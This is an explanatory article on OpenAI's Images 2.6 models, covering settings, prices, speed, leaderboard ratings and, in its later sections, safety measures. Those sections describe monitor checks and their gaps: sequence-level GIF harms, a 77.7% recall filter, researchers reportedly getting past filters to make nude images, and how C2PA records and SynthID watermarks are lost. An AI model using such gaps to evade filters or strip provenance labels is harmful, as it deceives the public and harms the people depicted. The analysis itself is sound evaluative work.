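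The two models may do some jobs equally well. In one of OpenAI's examples, the developer circles a striped vase in a kitchen photo and asks for it in cobalt blue. Both models recoloured the vase, kept the dried stems in it and removed the circle. But OpenAI chose the example and shows only one result from each model.

### Which model does ChatGPT use?

OpenAI presents Flare and Sunburst as a choice for developers, and it isn't clear which one draws the pictures in ChatGPT.

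The default model in ChatGPT Images 2.6 is probably Flare. The technology news site SiliconANGLE reported that Flare was the default in Images 2.5 when users first opened the app. OpenAI's announcement of 2.5 is consistent with this. After describing what was new in ChatGPT, OpenAI said Flare brought "the same improvements" to developers, while Sunburst offered extra precision and took longer.

OpenAI may have changed this in November, and ChatGPT may use Sunburst for some requests, such as those in thinking mode. A developer who wants to match a picture from ChatGPT should therefore try both models.

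### Quality and complexity

The quality setting controls how much visual detail the model can draw, such as the weave of a jumper or the small print on a bottle. Developers can choose low, medium, high, xhigh or max, or leave the choice to the model with "auto".

The complexity setting controls how much the model plans before it draws. It can be low, medium or high, and both models use high by default.

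Suppose a café asks for a picture of its menu. If the price of the soup appears next to the salad, the layout is wrong, and more planning might help. If every price is in the right place but too blurry to read, the café should raise the quality. OpenAI recommends changing only one of the two settings at a time, so the developer can tell which one made the difference.

OpenAI illustrates complexity with a paper-cut picture of a football team celebrating a championship. Sunburst drew it once at each level, with the same prompt, size and quality. At low complexity, the trophy had a crown. At medium, it had a laurel wreath, and the players' shirts had crests. Both pictures had a large banner in front of the team. At high complexity, the banner was in the stands, which left the foreground clear for the players.

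The third layout does sound better planned, but with only one picture per level, some of the differences could be chance. A fairer test would make twenty pictures at each level and count how often the banner gets in the way.

OpenAI recommends low complexity for focused edits and higher complexity for dense text, complicated layouts and pictures where objects have to relate to one another. The extra planning at higher complexity can take longer and may make little visible difference when the prompt already specifies the layout, text and style.

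Complexity defaults to high, so developers have to set it to low for small edits. Artlist calls the same control "Reasoning" and sets it to medium by default, so a prompt may give different results there than in OpenAI's API.

### Settings for three jobs

OpenAI's advice suggests these starting points:

| Job | Model | Quality | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick draft | Flare | Low | Low, or high to explore layouts |
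| Product photo edited five times | Sunburst | Medium | Low |
| Dense poster | Sunburst | High | High |

Low quality is enough for a quick draft. A café owner checking whether a pumpkin suits the autumn menu, for example, doesn't need to see the texture of its stem. Low complexity may save more time, but if the owner has no layout in mind, high complexity gives the model more room to generate one. The API can also return several pictures from one request, though the owner pays for each.

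Suppose a shampoo seller wants to make five edits to a product photo: change the background, recolour the cap, remove a price sticker, soften the shadow and translate the label. OpenAI recommends asking for one change at a time, sending each result back for the next edit, and repeating what has to stay the same. The seller should also compare the final picture with the original, because small errors can build up, as with Pip's hat.

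A school science fair poster might need to show twenty stalls, their times and a map. OpenAI recommends high quality for dense labels and advises putting the exact wording in quotation marks. Unusual names may need to be spelled out letter by letter. The model can still misplace text or add numbers that weren't in the prompt, so somebody has to check every line. It may be easier to have the model draw only the artwork and then add the timetable in a design program.

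### What OpenAI charges

OpenAI's *Flagship models*, its price list for developers, gives the same rates for Flare and Sunburst:

| Price per million tokens | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | $5.00 | $1.25 | – |
| Images | $8.00 | $2.00 | $30.00 |

An earlier version of OpenAI's price list shows the same rates for Images 2.5. Text output has no price because the models return only images.

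Cached input is material that OpenAI has recently processed for the same customer and can reuse. A shop that sends the same photo of a shampoo bottle with many requests could pay a quarter of the normal input price for the repeats.

The discount may not be available for 2.6 yet. For GPT-Image-2 and Images 2.5, OpenAI offers it only through the Responses API, a version of the API designed for conversations. OpenAI's developer *Changelog* doesn't list 2.6 for the Responses API.

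OpenAI also lists GPT-Image-2 at half price in a separate table, which is probably for developers who can wait longer for results. Neither 2.6 model appears in that table. Companies that need OpenAI to process their data in a particular region pay 10% more for models released since March 5, 2026.

Since October 28, eligible ChatGPT Pro and Business customers have been able to try the API without paying extra by claiming up to $500 a month in credits, according to OpenAI.

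### What one image costs

The price of a request depends on how many tokens of each kind it uses:

cost = (text input × $5 + image input × $8 + image output × $30) ÷ 1,000,000

OpenAI's calculator has a single entry for both 2.6 models, so Flare and Sunburst seem to use the same number of output tokens at the same settings. One of its estimates is 824 tokens for a picture, which comes to:

824 × $30 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.02472

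That is about 2.5 cents per picture, and a 100-token prompt adds 0.05 cents. At this rate, a thousand pictures cost about $25, and the $500 of credits would pay for around 20,000.

The number of tokens changes with quality and size. OpenAI estimated that a square GPT-Image-2 picture 1,024 pixels wide would cost 0.6 cents at low quality, 5.3 cents at medium and 21.1 cents at high. Larger pictures didn't always cost more. The estimate for a medium-quality portrait with 50% more pixels was 4.1 cents.

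Quality levels also mean different things for different models. In Moda's *GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst*, a software vendor's page of test pictures, a high-quality square photo of a coffee dripper cost 5.3 cents, the same as the price for medium quality with GPT-Image-2. A developer who moves from GPT-Image-2 to a newer model and keeps the setting on "high" may therefore pay much less, but might not get the detail they expected.

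Artlist also charges different prices for 2.5 and 2.6, even though OpenAI's token rates are the same for both. A medium-quality picture at Artlist's smallest size costs 90 credits with 2.6 and 80 with 2.5, but a high-quality picture one size up costs 110 with 2.6 and 140 with 2.5. The two versions may use different numbers of tokens, or Artlist may have set its prices differently.

The price of an edit also includes the attached original. If the shampoo photo takes 1,000 input tokens, each prompt takes 100 and each result takes 824 output tokens, one edit costs about 3.3 cents and all five cost about 17 cents. There is no extra fee for marking the area to change or for higher complexity.

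Failed attempts can matter more than any of these differences. OpenAI advises developers to track the cost per accepted image:

cost per accepted image = cost per attempt ÷ share of attempts accepted

Flare and Sunburst have the same rates, so the one that needs fewer attempts will be cheaper per usable picture. For example, if a furniture maker could use half of Flare's pictures and 80% of Sunburst's (invented percentages), each usable picture would cost 4.9 cents with Flare and 3.1 cents with Sunburst.

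### Requesting and paying for a GIF

A developer could ask for a twelve-frame GIF of a waving cat by sending these settings to the API:

```
{
  "model": "gpt-image-2.6-flare",
  "prompt": "A cartoon cat raises one paw, waves, and lowers it to its starting pose. Keep the camera still.",
  "output_format": "gif",
  "frame_count": 12,
  "frame_duration_ms": 100,
  "size": "512x512",
  "quality": "medium"
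}
```

The size applies to each frame. The request doesn't set complexity, so Flare will default to high. To start from a photo of a real cat, the developer would send the photo and the same settings to the API's edits endpoint.

The API returns the GIF as a long string of text, which the developer's software converts into a file.

OpenAI bills image output by the token, with no separate price per frame or GIF. The cost of the waving cat therefore depends on how OpenAI counts tokens for its twelve frames, and OpenAI doesn't publish a token count for GIFs.

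If OpenAI counts each frame as a full picture of 824 tokens, the GIF uses 9,888 tokens and costs about 30 cents. That is probably near the upper end for these settings, since each frame is small.

The GIF would be much cheaper if the model drew all the frames on one sheet and OpenAI counted the sheet as one picture. Twelve frames of 512 by 512 pixels have three times as many pixels as a square 1,024 pixels wide. If that square took 824 tokens and the count rose in proportion to the pixels, the sheet would take 2,472 tokens and cost about 7.4 cents. This is a rough estimate, because the GPT-Image-2 prices show that tokens don't always rise with size.

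Artlist charges as if every frame were a separate picture. A medium-quality frame costs 90 credits, the same as a small still, so twelve frames cost 1,080. OpenAI may bill Artlist the same way, or Artlist may have chosen a simple rule that is sure to cover its costs.

Developers can find out by making one GIF and checking the token count that the API reports. It would be sensible to do this before offering GIFs to customers, because 10,000 of these cat GIFs a month would cost about $740 on the lower estimate and $3,000 on the higher one.

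For each SVG, OpenAI charges for an ordinary picture, which the API uses as a reference, and for the tokens a second model uses to convert it. Developers can't supply the reference picture themselves because the API doesn't return SVGs from edits, so the juice bar would still have to trace its finished picture of Pip in a design program.

### Does 2.6 lack anything that 2.5 has?

Artlist offers transparent backgrounds and the two highest quality levels, xhigh and max, only with Images 2.5.

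These limits apply to Artlist's service, not to the models. OpenAI says Flare and Sunburst 2.6 both support transparent backgrounds and quality settings up to max. Artlist may have needed more time to add these options. One of OpenAI's examples cuts a shampoo bottle out of a photo and leaves the background transparent. SVGs can also have transparent backgrounds, but OpenAI doesn't list the option for GIFs.

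The Responses API is a more likely gap. In that API, a language model responds to the user and calls the image model when a picture is needed. If the user writes "now make it look realistic", the language model can identify which picture "it" refers to and request the edit. The language model also rewrites prompts to improve the results. In one of OpenAI's examples, it expanded a short request for a cat hugging an otter with instructions that both animals should look cute and friendly.

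In September, OpenAI released 2.5 and listed it for both the Responses API and the simpler Image API, which handles single requests. The November entry lists 2.6 only for the Image API, and the developer guide's instructions for choosing a model in the Responses API still list only the 2.5 models. OpenAI may add 2.6 to the Responses API later. Until then, a developer building a chat app with 2.6 has to keep track of the latest picture and send it back with each edit.

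Such a developer could also stay with 2.5 for now. The token rates are the same, and OpenAI added markup to 2.5 on the day it released 2.6. The app would lack GIFs, SVGs and the complexity setting, and it would eventually need to move to a newer model, because OpenAI retires its older ones. OpenAI shut down gpt-image-1 in October, about eighteen months after releasing it to developers.

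## Is Images 2.6 faster and better?

Images 2.6 is probably faster than Images 2.5. It is less clear whether its still pictures are better, because voters on one public ranking liked art from the two versions about equally.

### What does "50% faster" mean?

OpenAI says Images 2.6 makes images "50% faster than before", which could mean that the model works at 1.5 times its old speed or that each image takes half as long. If a picture used to take 12 seconds, it would now take 8 seconds in the first case (12 ÷ 1.5) and 6 seconds in the second (12 × 0.5). For a shop that makes a hundred pictures one after another, the difference is more than three minutes.

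Literally, "50% faster" means that speed rose by half, which is how mochongyu understood it. But people also use the phrase loosely to mean that something takes half the time. OpenAI was clearer in September, when it said that Images 2.5 had reduced latency by "up to 50%" compared with Images 2.0.

"Before" probably refers to Images 2.5, which OpenAI said was up to twice as fast as 2.0. If the November comparison were also with 2.0, then Images 2.6 would be at best about as fast as 2.5, and OpenAI would be unlikely to advertise that.

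It isn't clear whether the improvement is the same for Flare and Sunburst, or at every quality setting. OpenAI's six-second figure for Flare applies only at low quality and is a best case, so a typical picture will take longer.

### What have outsiders timed?

Most outside timings are of older models. mochongyu's GIF took 66 seconds to generate with Images 2.6, but Images 2.5 couldn't make GIFs, so there is no earlier time to compare it with.

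The best starting point for still pictures is GPT-Image-2, the API version of Images 2.0. BudgetPixel (2026), a site that sells access to image models, made 306 attempts with it at default settings. The median time for a square picture was 59.3 seconds.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, reported in September that Images 2.5 took less than half as long as GPT-Image-2, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *GPT Images 2.5 tops the image quality charts at the same price* (2026). This supports OpenAI's September claim that the model was faster. OpenAI also described Flare 2.5 as two to four times as fast as GPT-Image-2, SiliconANGLE reported.

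If GPT-Image-2 takes about 60 seconds and Images 2.5 takes 30, a rough estimate for Images 2.6 is 20 seconds if its speed rose by half, or 15 if its latency fell by half. The real times could be quite different because the models have different default settings, and 2.6 defaults to high complexity.

At least one rival is probably about as fast. Microsoft AI's *Pushing the quality-cost frontier with MAI Image 2.6* describes MAI Image 2.6 Flash as 2.8 times faster than GPT-Image-2 at medium quality. (The shared version number is a coincidence.) On the estimate above, OpenAI's 2.6 would be three or four times as fast as GPT-Image-2. This comparison combines claims from two companies, each of which chose its own test.

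Developers considering a switch should time their own prompts, preferably at different hours of the day, because busy servers can slow any of these models.

### How do votes become a rating?

Picture quality is harder to measure than speed. Much of the evidence comes from public leaderboards such as those of Arena and Artificial Analysis. A visitor sees two pictures made from the same prompt, without knowing which model made which, and picks the better one. If the prompt was "a fox reading a newspaper on a train", the visitor may have to decide whether a more convincing fox matters more than a more readable newspaper.

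The leaderboard turns these choices into Elo ratings, a system that comes from chess. On the standard scale, the gap between two ratings predicts how often model A will beat model B:

chance that A wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

Two models with the same rating should each win half the time. In the traditional version of Elo, each result then changes the ratings:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − predicted chance)

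The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how much one vote counts. If K is 10 and the favourite is predicted to win 80% of the time, it gains 2 points for a win and loses 8 for a loss. If it does win 80% of the time, its gains and losses balance and its rating settles. Some leaderboards instead calculate all the ratings at once from the full record of votes, but a gap between two ratings still means much the same thing.

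In April, Images 2.0 led Google's Nano Banana 2 by 242 points on Arena, which implies that it would win about 80% of direct comparisons. Its leads in editing were smaller, at 125 points for edits to a single image and 90 for edits using several, according to Arena. Those leads imply win rates of 67% and 63%, so even when OpenAI was unusually far ahead, the runner-up would be expected to win about a third of the editing votes.

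Only the gaps between ratings are meaningful. Artificial Analysis gave GPT-Image-2 a rating of 1,339 in an earlier version of its leaderboard and 1,171 in late September. A leaderboard's scale can shift as it adds models and votes, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean the model got worse. For the same reason, the 1,512 points that Images 2.0 had on Arena in April aren't comparable with a newer model's score in November.

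### Where does 2.6 rank?

On November 29, Arena (2026) ranked Sunburst 2.5 first for art prompts with 1,422 points, followed by Sunburst 2.6 with 1,418 and the next model with 1,391. With a four-point gap, 2.5 would be expected to win 50.6% of the votes between the top two, which is practically a tie. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of Arena's results by the Chinese technology site IT之家, treats models as tied when the gap is within the margin of error.

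The result may slightly favor 2.5. Arena labels the 2.6 entry "Medium", which probably refers to its quality setting, while the 2.5 entry has no label. If 2.5 ran at a higher setting, 2.6 did about as well with less detailed images.

Results for art might also differ from those for other kinds of pictures, such as product photos or posters. It isn't clear where Flare 2.6 ranks, or how either 2.6 model ranks for editing, which Arena scores separately.

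Seedream 5.5, a new competitor from ByteDance, entered Arena's image ranking in 11th place in the last week of November. Its 1,296 points were the highest score of any Chinese model. IT之家 warns against comparing scores from different Arena rankings, so the gap between that score and Sunburst's art score doesn't mean much.

Arena also scores the best open model, Qwen-Image-2.1, at 86% of the leader's art score. The gap is about 200 points, so the leader should win roughly three-quarters of their direct comparisons.

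A fuller comparison with rivals comes from late September, before 2.6 came out. Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* then had OpenAI in the top three places. The last column below uses the Elo formula to predict how often Sunburst 2.5 would win against each model:

| Model | Company | Rating | Predicted wins for Sunburst 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunburst 2.5 (max quality) | OpenAI | 1,195 | – |
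| Flare 2.5 (max quality) | OpenAI | 1,189 | 51% |
| GPT-Image-2 (high quality) | OpenAI | 1,171 | 53% |
| Grok Imagine Image 2.0 | SpaceXAI | 1,153 | 56% |
| MAI-Image-2.6 | Microsoft | 1,148 | 57% |
| Nano Banana 2 | Google | 1,124 | 60% |
| Muse Image | Meta | 1,112 | 62% |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | ByteDance | 1,079 | 66% |

The differences between the top models are small. Voters showed little preference between Sunburst and Flare, so a user who wants a single picture may gain little by waiting for Sunburst. Google's Nano Banana 2, released in February, would still be expected to win two votes in five.

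OpenAI's two newest models in the table also ran at their highest quality setting, which costs about 21 cents a picture, more than five times Microsoft's price. Cheaper settings may not produce pictures as good as the ones people voted on.

BudgetPixel's voters also slightly preferred Sunburst 2.5 to GPT-Image-2. Sunburst won 166 of their direct comparisons, lost 129 and tied 39. Excluding ties, it won 56%, fairly close to the 53% that Artificial Analysis' ratings predict.

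Leaderboards don't always agree so well. GPT-Image-2 led Nano Banana 2 by 242 points on Arena in April but by 47 on Artificial Analysis in September. Those leads predict that it would win 80% and 57% of comparisons, respectively. Arena's score came from the first hours after the launch, and the two sites have different voters and prompts. So a big lead on one leaderboard is weaker evidence than a moderate lead on several.

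The best model for generating pictures may not be the best at editing them. Microsoft AI reported that MAI-Image-2.6 ranked first for editing on Artificial Analysis while it ranked second for generating pictures from text.

### How well does it handle text, layout and edits?

Votes show which picture people prefer, but not whether it is correct. A voter may choose the prettier of two concert posters without noticing that it has the wrong date.

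OpenAI says that Flare 2.6 produces better layouts for posters and product displays, and that Sunburst 2.6 better preserves people, products and brand details over a series of edits. Early reviewers mostly tried the new GIFs, so the outside evidence on layouts and edits comes from earlier models.

The Next Web reported a claimed text accuracy of about 99% in any language for Images 2.0, and noted that independent tests would have to confirm it. Even 99% may not be enough for a poster with a lot of text. If the figure refers to single letters and the mistakes are independent, a shop sign with ten letters will be perfect about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰), but a poster with 300 letters only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰).

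The programmer Simon Willison tried a harder edit with Sunburst 2.5 in his *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026). He gave it a line chart of how much OpenAI's researchers spend on coding agents, and the prompt "add a raccoon scientist studying the chart thoughtfully". It added a raccoon in glasses and a lab coat, with its chin in its hand. The chart behind it still had a readable title, dates along the bottom and dollar amounts up the side.

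The model also added things Willison hadn't asked for, including a mug with OpenAI's logo and three books with legible titles such as "PRODUCTIVITY". These suit a joke picture, but a company might not want them in its annual report. Editing a chart this way is also risky, because the model can redraw the line slightly higher or lower and the picture will still look right. Putting the original chart back afterwards avoids this problem.

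This was a single edit. To find out whether 2.6 is better over several rounds of edits, someone would have to put the same photo through the same sequence with both versions and check what had changed by the end.

Larger comparisons of GPT-Image-2 give conflicting results on how well it follows instructions. *Best AI Image Models 2026* (Rebules, 2026) reported that thirteen production professionals found it strong at following prompts and at realistic commercial work, though slow. On BudgetPixel, it ranked ninth of 24 models at following prompts, its weakest category. Professionals may write more detailed prompts than the site's visitors, or judge the results differently. Rebules and BudgetPixel both sell AI images, so they have an interest in how people choose between models.

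Rebules found that the best model depended on the job. For example, the professionals favoured Qwen Image 2 for controlled editing and Nano Banana 2 for trying out many versions quickly. The article also describes obvious failures, such as broken anatomy and gibberish text, as increasingly rare among the top models. That would help explain why Sunburst 2.5 and 2.6 are so hard to separate by voting.

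### Do these rankings say anything about GIFs?

A high rating for still pictures suggests that a model can draw a good cat, but it doesn't show that the model can draw the same cat nine times or make the end of a loop connect to its beginning.

Realistic fur might also win votes for a model, but much of that detail would disappear in a GIF's 256 colours, so a model with simpler, bolder drawings could make better stickers.

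Arena has separate rankings for video, including one for videos made from a still image, but Images 2.6 wouldn't fit naturally in those either, because its GIFs have so few frames. In a useful vote, people would watch two GIFs loop side by side a few times before choosing, both made from the same prompt with the same number of frames.

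## How are harmful GIFs blocked and AI images labelled?

OpenAI tries to stop harmful GIFs by checking the user's request, any attached pictures and the finished result. It also labels the pictures its models make so that people can later find out where they came from.

### Checks before and after drawing

OpenAI described its checks in the September system card for Images 2.5. Suppose someone uploads a photo of a classmate and asks the model to give him a black eye. A language model reads the request first and can refuse it. If the request gets through, a second model called the monitor examines the text and the photo. OpenAI also analyses the text and photo together to catch malicious edits. In this example, the photo alone is an ordinary school portrait, and the same instruction would be fine for a drawing of a boxer.

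If the monitor finds nothing wrong, the image model draws the picture, and the monitor checks it before the user sees it. This last check is useful because a harmless request can still produce a bad picture. For example, a request for a day at the beach might produce people wearing less clothing than the user expected.

OpenAI based the safeguards for Images 2.0 on those for Images 1.5, and the safeguards for Images 2.5 on those for Images 2.0. The safeguards for Images 2.6 probably work in much the same way.

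The monitor also looks for information that could help someone make a biological weapon, since a picture can contain written instructions or a diagram. OpenAI tested the 2.5 models' knowledge by giving them questions from its tests for language models and having them write their reasoning and answers inside a picture. Neither Flare nor Sunburst reached the level OpenAI calls "High" for biology or for cyberattacks. As a precaution, OpenAI still applied the biological safeguards it uses for models at that level. Automated systems and human reviewers also look for repeated misuse of this kind, and OpenAI suspends some of the accounts involved.

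### What motion adds

A GIF is harder to check than a still picture because the harm can come from the sequence of frames. A Star of David that turns into a rat is antisemitic, though neither picture is hateful by itself. Two clothed characters standing close together can look innocent in every frame but move in a sexual way. A filter that checked each frame separately would probably miss both.

It could also block harmless GIFs. A person waving hello may hold one arm straight out for a fifth of a second, and that frame might look like a Nazi salute even though the full GIF clearly shows a wave.

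More frames also mean more chances for a false alarm. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless pictures and its mistakes are independent, about 15% of harmless sixteen-frame GIFs will have at least one frame flagged (1 − 0.99¹⁶). The real figure should be lower, because neighbouring frames look alike and a filter will usually give them the same result.

So the filter needs to examine the frames together and in order. If Images 2.6 draws them all on one sheet, as seems likely, the monitor could check the sheet as a single picture. If the written request describes the movement, the language model may also detect a problem before any frames are drawn. But this won't help much if the user uploads a photo and only writes "make this funny".

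Editing one frame can change the meaning of the whole sequence, so OpenAI would need to check the full GIF again after each edit.

### How much does the GIF filter catch?

OpenAI's system card for Images 2.6 gives the GIF filter's recall as 77.7%. Recall is the share of rule-breaking GIFs that the filter catches:

recall = caught ÷ (caught + missed)

Of 1,000 GIFs that break the rules, a filter with this recall would catch 777 and miss 223.

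The 22% is the share of harmful GIFs that the filter misses, not the share of GIFs people receive that are harmful. The second share also depends on how common harmful GIFs are, which doesn't affect recall. If users made a million GIFs and 100 of them broke the rules, the filter would miss about 22. If 10,000 broke the rules, it would miss about 2,230.

The check on the request should stop some harmful GIFs before the model draws them. If it stopped 80% and the GIF filter caught 77.7% of the rest, 4.5% would reach users (0.2 × 0.223). The 80% is invented, and the two checks probably wouldn't work this well together, because a request subtle enough to pass the first is also more likely to produce a GIF that passes the second.

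### Is that worse than for still pictures?

The filter for GIFs seems weaker than the safeguards for still pictures, though the best comparison is rough. OpenAI tested Images 2.5 with prompts it wrote to produce pictures that break its rules. An unsafe picture would have reached the user for 1.09% of the prompts with Sunburst and 1.41% with Flare.

It would be wrong to set those figures against the 22.3% of harmful GIFs that the filter misses, because most of the prompts led to harmless pictures. With Sunburst, 77.0% of them did, and OpenAI's safeguards blocked another 21.9%. Leaving out the harmless pictures gives a figure closer to recall:

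Sunburst: 21.9 ÷ (21.9 + 1.09) = 95%

Flare: 19.2 ÷ (19.2 + 1.41) = 93%

By this measure, the safeguards missed 5% to 7% of harmful still pictures and 22% of harmful GIFs, but OpenAI used different test material for the two. The still-picture figures also cover all the checks together, including refusals before the model drew anything, and these should catch more than a single filter would.

Some of the requests that OpenAI blocked might have produced harmless pictures, which would make the 95% figure too high. This probably matters less, because even if a quarter of Sunburst's blocks were unnecessary, the figure would fall only to 94%.

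The results for Images 2.5 also vary by subject. The last two columns below use the same calculation as above:

| Subject | Unsafe pictures shown, Sunburst | Unsafe pictures shown, Flare | Share caught, Sunburst | Share caught, Flare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.52% | 1.04% | 99% | 99% |
| Hate | 0.36% | 0.36% | 97% | 97% |
| Violence and gore | 0.64% | 1.93% | 96% | 86% |
| Extremism | 0.00% | 0.00% | 100% | 100% |
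| Self-harm | 1.13% | 1.13% | 95% | 95% |
| Political | 0.35% | 0.71% | 96% | 92% |
| Abuse | 1.69% | 2.54% | 94% | 89% |
| Wrongdoing | 2.86% | 3.27% | 78% | 74% |
| Other | 1.64% | 1.53% | 94% | 93% |

The safeguards did worst on wrongdoing, where they caught about the same share as the GIF filter does, so recall of 70–79% isn't unique to GIFs.

Some of these percentages come from very few pictures. The extremism results are consistent with a set of 39 prompts. If the true failure rate were 5%, a test of that size would still find no failures 14% of the time (0.95³⁹), so the zero doesn't rule out a rate that high. The wrongdoing results are consistent with 245 prompts, with seven unsafe pictures from Sunburst and eight from Flare.

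OpenAI found no statistically significant difference between Images 2.5 and Images 2.0 in how often an unsafe picture got through. It warns that the automated labels it used may contain errors.

For GIFs, the sexual category may be the most worrying. When OpenAI tested prompts meant to produce hateful images, Sunburst produced something harmless 88% of the time, so there was usually nothing to block. With sexual prompts, it did so only 10% of the time, and the safeguards had to block almost everything else. If Images 2.6 responds to sexual prompts in the same way, a weaker filter for GIFs would matter more for sexual content than for other categories.

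### What have outsiders found?

Outside researchers reported two failures of OpenAI's image safeguards in the months before Images 2.6 came out. In June, the British security start-up Mindgard got ChatGPT to make sexualised and graphically violent pictures, according to B2B News' *ChatGPT safeguards questioned after violent image test* (2026). OpenAI said it had acted on the findings.

gen-ai.news' *OpenAI, Google pushing new AI models easily tricked into making nudes* (2026) reported that in October researchers obtained nude pictures from recent OpenAI and Google models, using a method that worked fairly consistently. In OpenAI's own test of Images 2.5, only about 1% of sexual prompts ended in an unsafe picture. Both results can be true because OpenAI used a fixed set of prompts, whereas people trying to get past a filter can keep writing new ones and share whatever works.

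Both reports came out before Images 2.6, so they don't cover its GIF filter, but they suggest that real recall against determined users could be lower than 77.7%.

### What about false alarms?

A filter that blocked every GIF would have a recall of 100%, so the number of harmless pictures a filter blocks also matters. In *API Issue*, a complaint on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer described asking GPT-Image-2 for a television aerobics class with two hosts in goth make-up and leotards. OpenAI's system blocked the finished picture as sexual, even though the developer had set moderation to "low". The developer said ChatGPT always accepted such requests.

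That is one person's account of an older model. But OpenAI reports 4 billion images a week, so if its filters wrongly blocked even one harmless image in a thousand, users would lose about 4 million a week.

Most such filters give each picture a score and block it if the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful pictures but also blocks more harmless ones. OpenAI could therefore raise the GIF filter's recall, the share of harmful GIFs it catches, by making it stricter, but users would see more refusals for GIFs of ordinary dancing or wrestling.

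The share of flagged pictures that really are harmful is called precision:

precision = harmful pictures flagged ÷ all pictures flagged

Precision can be low even when a filter rarely makes mistakes. In the earlier example of a million GIFs with 100 harmful ones, if the filter wrongly flagged 0.1% of the harmless GIFs, it would catch 78 harmful GIFs and block about 1,000 harmless ones, so only 7% of the GIFs it flagged would be harmful.

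### Child sexual abuse material

OpenAI recently made its detection of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) more precise. On November 16, it released a classifier, a program that scores pictures, to help other companies find such material, including AI-generated images. OpenAI built it with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American charity, according to *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (Technopolis News, 2026). In early tests with partner companies, the classifier flagged 48% fewer images while catching the same number of abusive ones.

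Suppose a company's old system flagged 1,000 images, 200 of them abusive, and the new one flagged 520, including the same 200. Precision would rise from 20% to 38%, which fits the report that flagged images were about twice as likely to be abusive. Recall would stay the same, because both systems caught 200 abusive images. Human reviewers would have 480 fewer images to check.

It isn't clear whether Images 2.6 uses this classifier, which OpenAI released twelve days after the image model. OpenAI said in September that it ran more than one set of evaluations for the higher-risk categories involving minors.

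OpenAI (2026) also took the unusual step of publishing a model card for the classifier, which gives its test results, performance for different demographic groups and known limitations. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) wrote in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that platforms had relied on fewer than a handful of opaque classifiers to find new abuse images. They argued that publishing the results helps companies use a detection system well and improve it. The same argument applies to the GIF filter, because a company that offers GIFs through the API needs to know how much checking to do itself.

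ChatGPT now warns people who try to make material that sexualises children, points them to specialist support and suspends their accounts for 24 hours. Repeat offenders can lose their accounts permanently. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* presents these measures as a way to interrupt harmful behaviour as well as detect it.

### Can users animate real people?

Users can probably make a GIF of themselves laughing or waving, since ChatGPT already accepts selfies for trying on clothes.

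OpenAI's rules forbid some pictures of real people. In September, OpenAI warned that the greater realism of Images 2.5 could make deepfakes (realistic fakes of real people or events) more convincing. It said that political, sexual or otherwise sensitive deepfakes break its usage policies. In October 2025, those policies also banned using someone's likeness without consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic.

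Under these rules, a GIF of a friend blowing out birthday candles should be fine if the friend agrees, but a realistic GIF of the local mayor pocketing an envelope of cash wouldn't be. Motion makes the mayor GIF worse, because a still picture of the mayor beside an envelope could have an innocent explanation.

OpenAI was stricter when it launched its video model Sora 2 in September 2025. According to the *Sora 2 System Card*, it restricted all video uploads and uploads of pictures that showed a photorealistic person, and set tighter limits on content involving minors.

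The rules may be hard to apply to private individuals. A filter might recognise the president of France, but it can't determine whether the woman in an uploaded photo is the user, a friend who agreed or a stranger who didn't. It can only assess what the user wants to do with the photo.

### Can users animate copyrighted characters?

OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers from infringing other people's rights, including copyright. A person who asks for a GIF of Homer Simpson may be breaking the terms even if the model draws it. A parody may be legal in one country but not in another, and selling a GIF is legally riskier than sending it to a friend.

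It isn't clear how often Images 2.6 refuses such requests. OpenAI didn't name copyright among the subjects of its Images 2.5 tests, so those results don't help. mochongyu did get GIFs of the fat blue fish associated with DeepSeek, but that is a popular internet character whose owner may not object to copies.

A business that wants to avoid the problem can animate a mascot it owns, as OpenAI's launch post suggests. It should still check that the result doesn't look too much like somebody else's character.

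### How C2PA metadata works

OpenAI labels pictures in two ways. One is C2PA metadata, information attached to a file that records where the file came from. C2PA stands for the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, the group of technology and media companies behind the standard.

When ChatGPT makes a picture, OpenAI's software can attach a record that an AI model generated it. The software calculates a hash, a short string of characters that depends on the file's contents, and signs the record and the hash with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public certificate. If someone changes a single pixel, the hash no longer matches, and the checking software reports that the file has changed.

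This makes the record hard to forge but doesn't stop anyone from removing it. A screenshot of the cat is a new file without the record. Many websites and messaging apps also remove metadata when people upload pictures, usually to save space or protect privacy. A picture without a C2PA record may therefore be a real photo or an AI image that has lost its record.

### How SynthID works

The other label is SynthID, Google DeepMind's invisible watermark. OpenAI said in September that it was adding SynthID to images from ChatGPT, Codex and the API.

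SynthID slightly changes the colours of a picture's pixels in a pattern that people can't see but detection software can find. Since this watermark is part of the picture, it can survive a screenshot, which makes it a useful backup for C2PA. The pattern extends across the picture, so it can usually survive moderate cropping or compression too.

Heavy editing can still destroy it. If someone shrinks the cat image to the size of a postage stamp, blurs it or has another AI model redraw it, the detector may find nothing.

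Both labels show that someone used an AI tool, but not how much of the picture is invented. If someone asked ChatGPT to remove a lamp post from a real wedding photo, the edited photo would have the same watermark as a fully generated wedding picture. The C2PA record can be more informative because it can list edits separately.

OpenAI acknowledges that no single method is enough.

### Do the labels survive in a GIF?

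The C2PA standard for recording where an image came from supports GIFs. The record goes in a part of the file that ordinary viewers skip, so it doesn't affect the animation. It isn't clear whether OpenAI adds one to GIFs from Images 2.6.

If it does, many of the records won't last long. Some social networks and messaging apps turn GIFs into silent videos, which are smaller. This removes the record unless the service copies it across. Changing the GIF's speed or cropping it in another program can also remove the record.

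The GIF format's limit of 256 colours causes a different problem for SynthID. Suppose the watermark raises a pixel's brightness from 120 to 121, and the nearest values in the colour table are 118 and 130. The software rounds both 120 and 121 to 118, so the change disappears.

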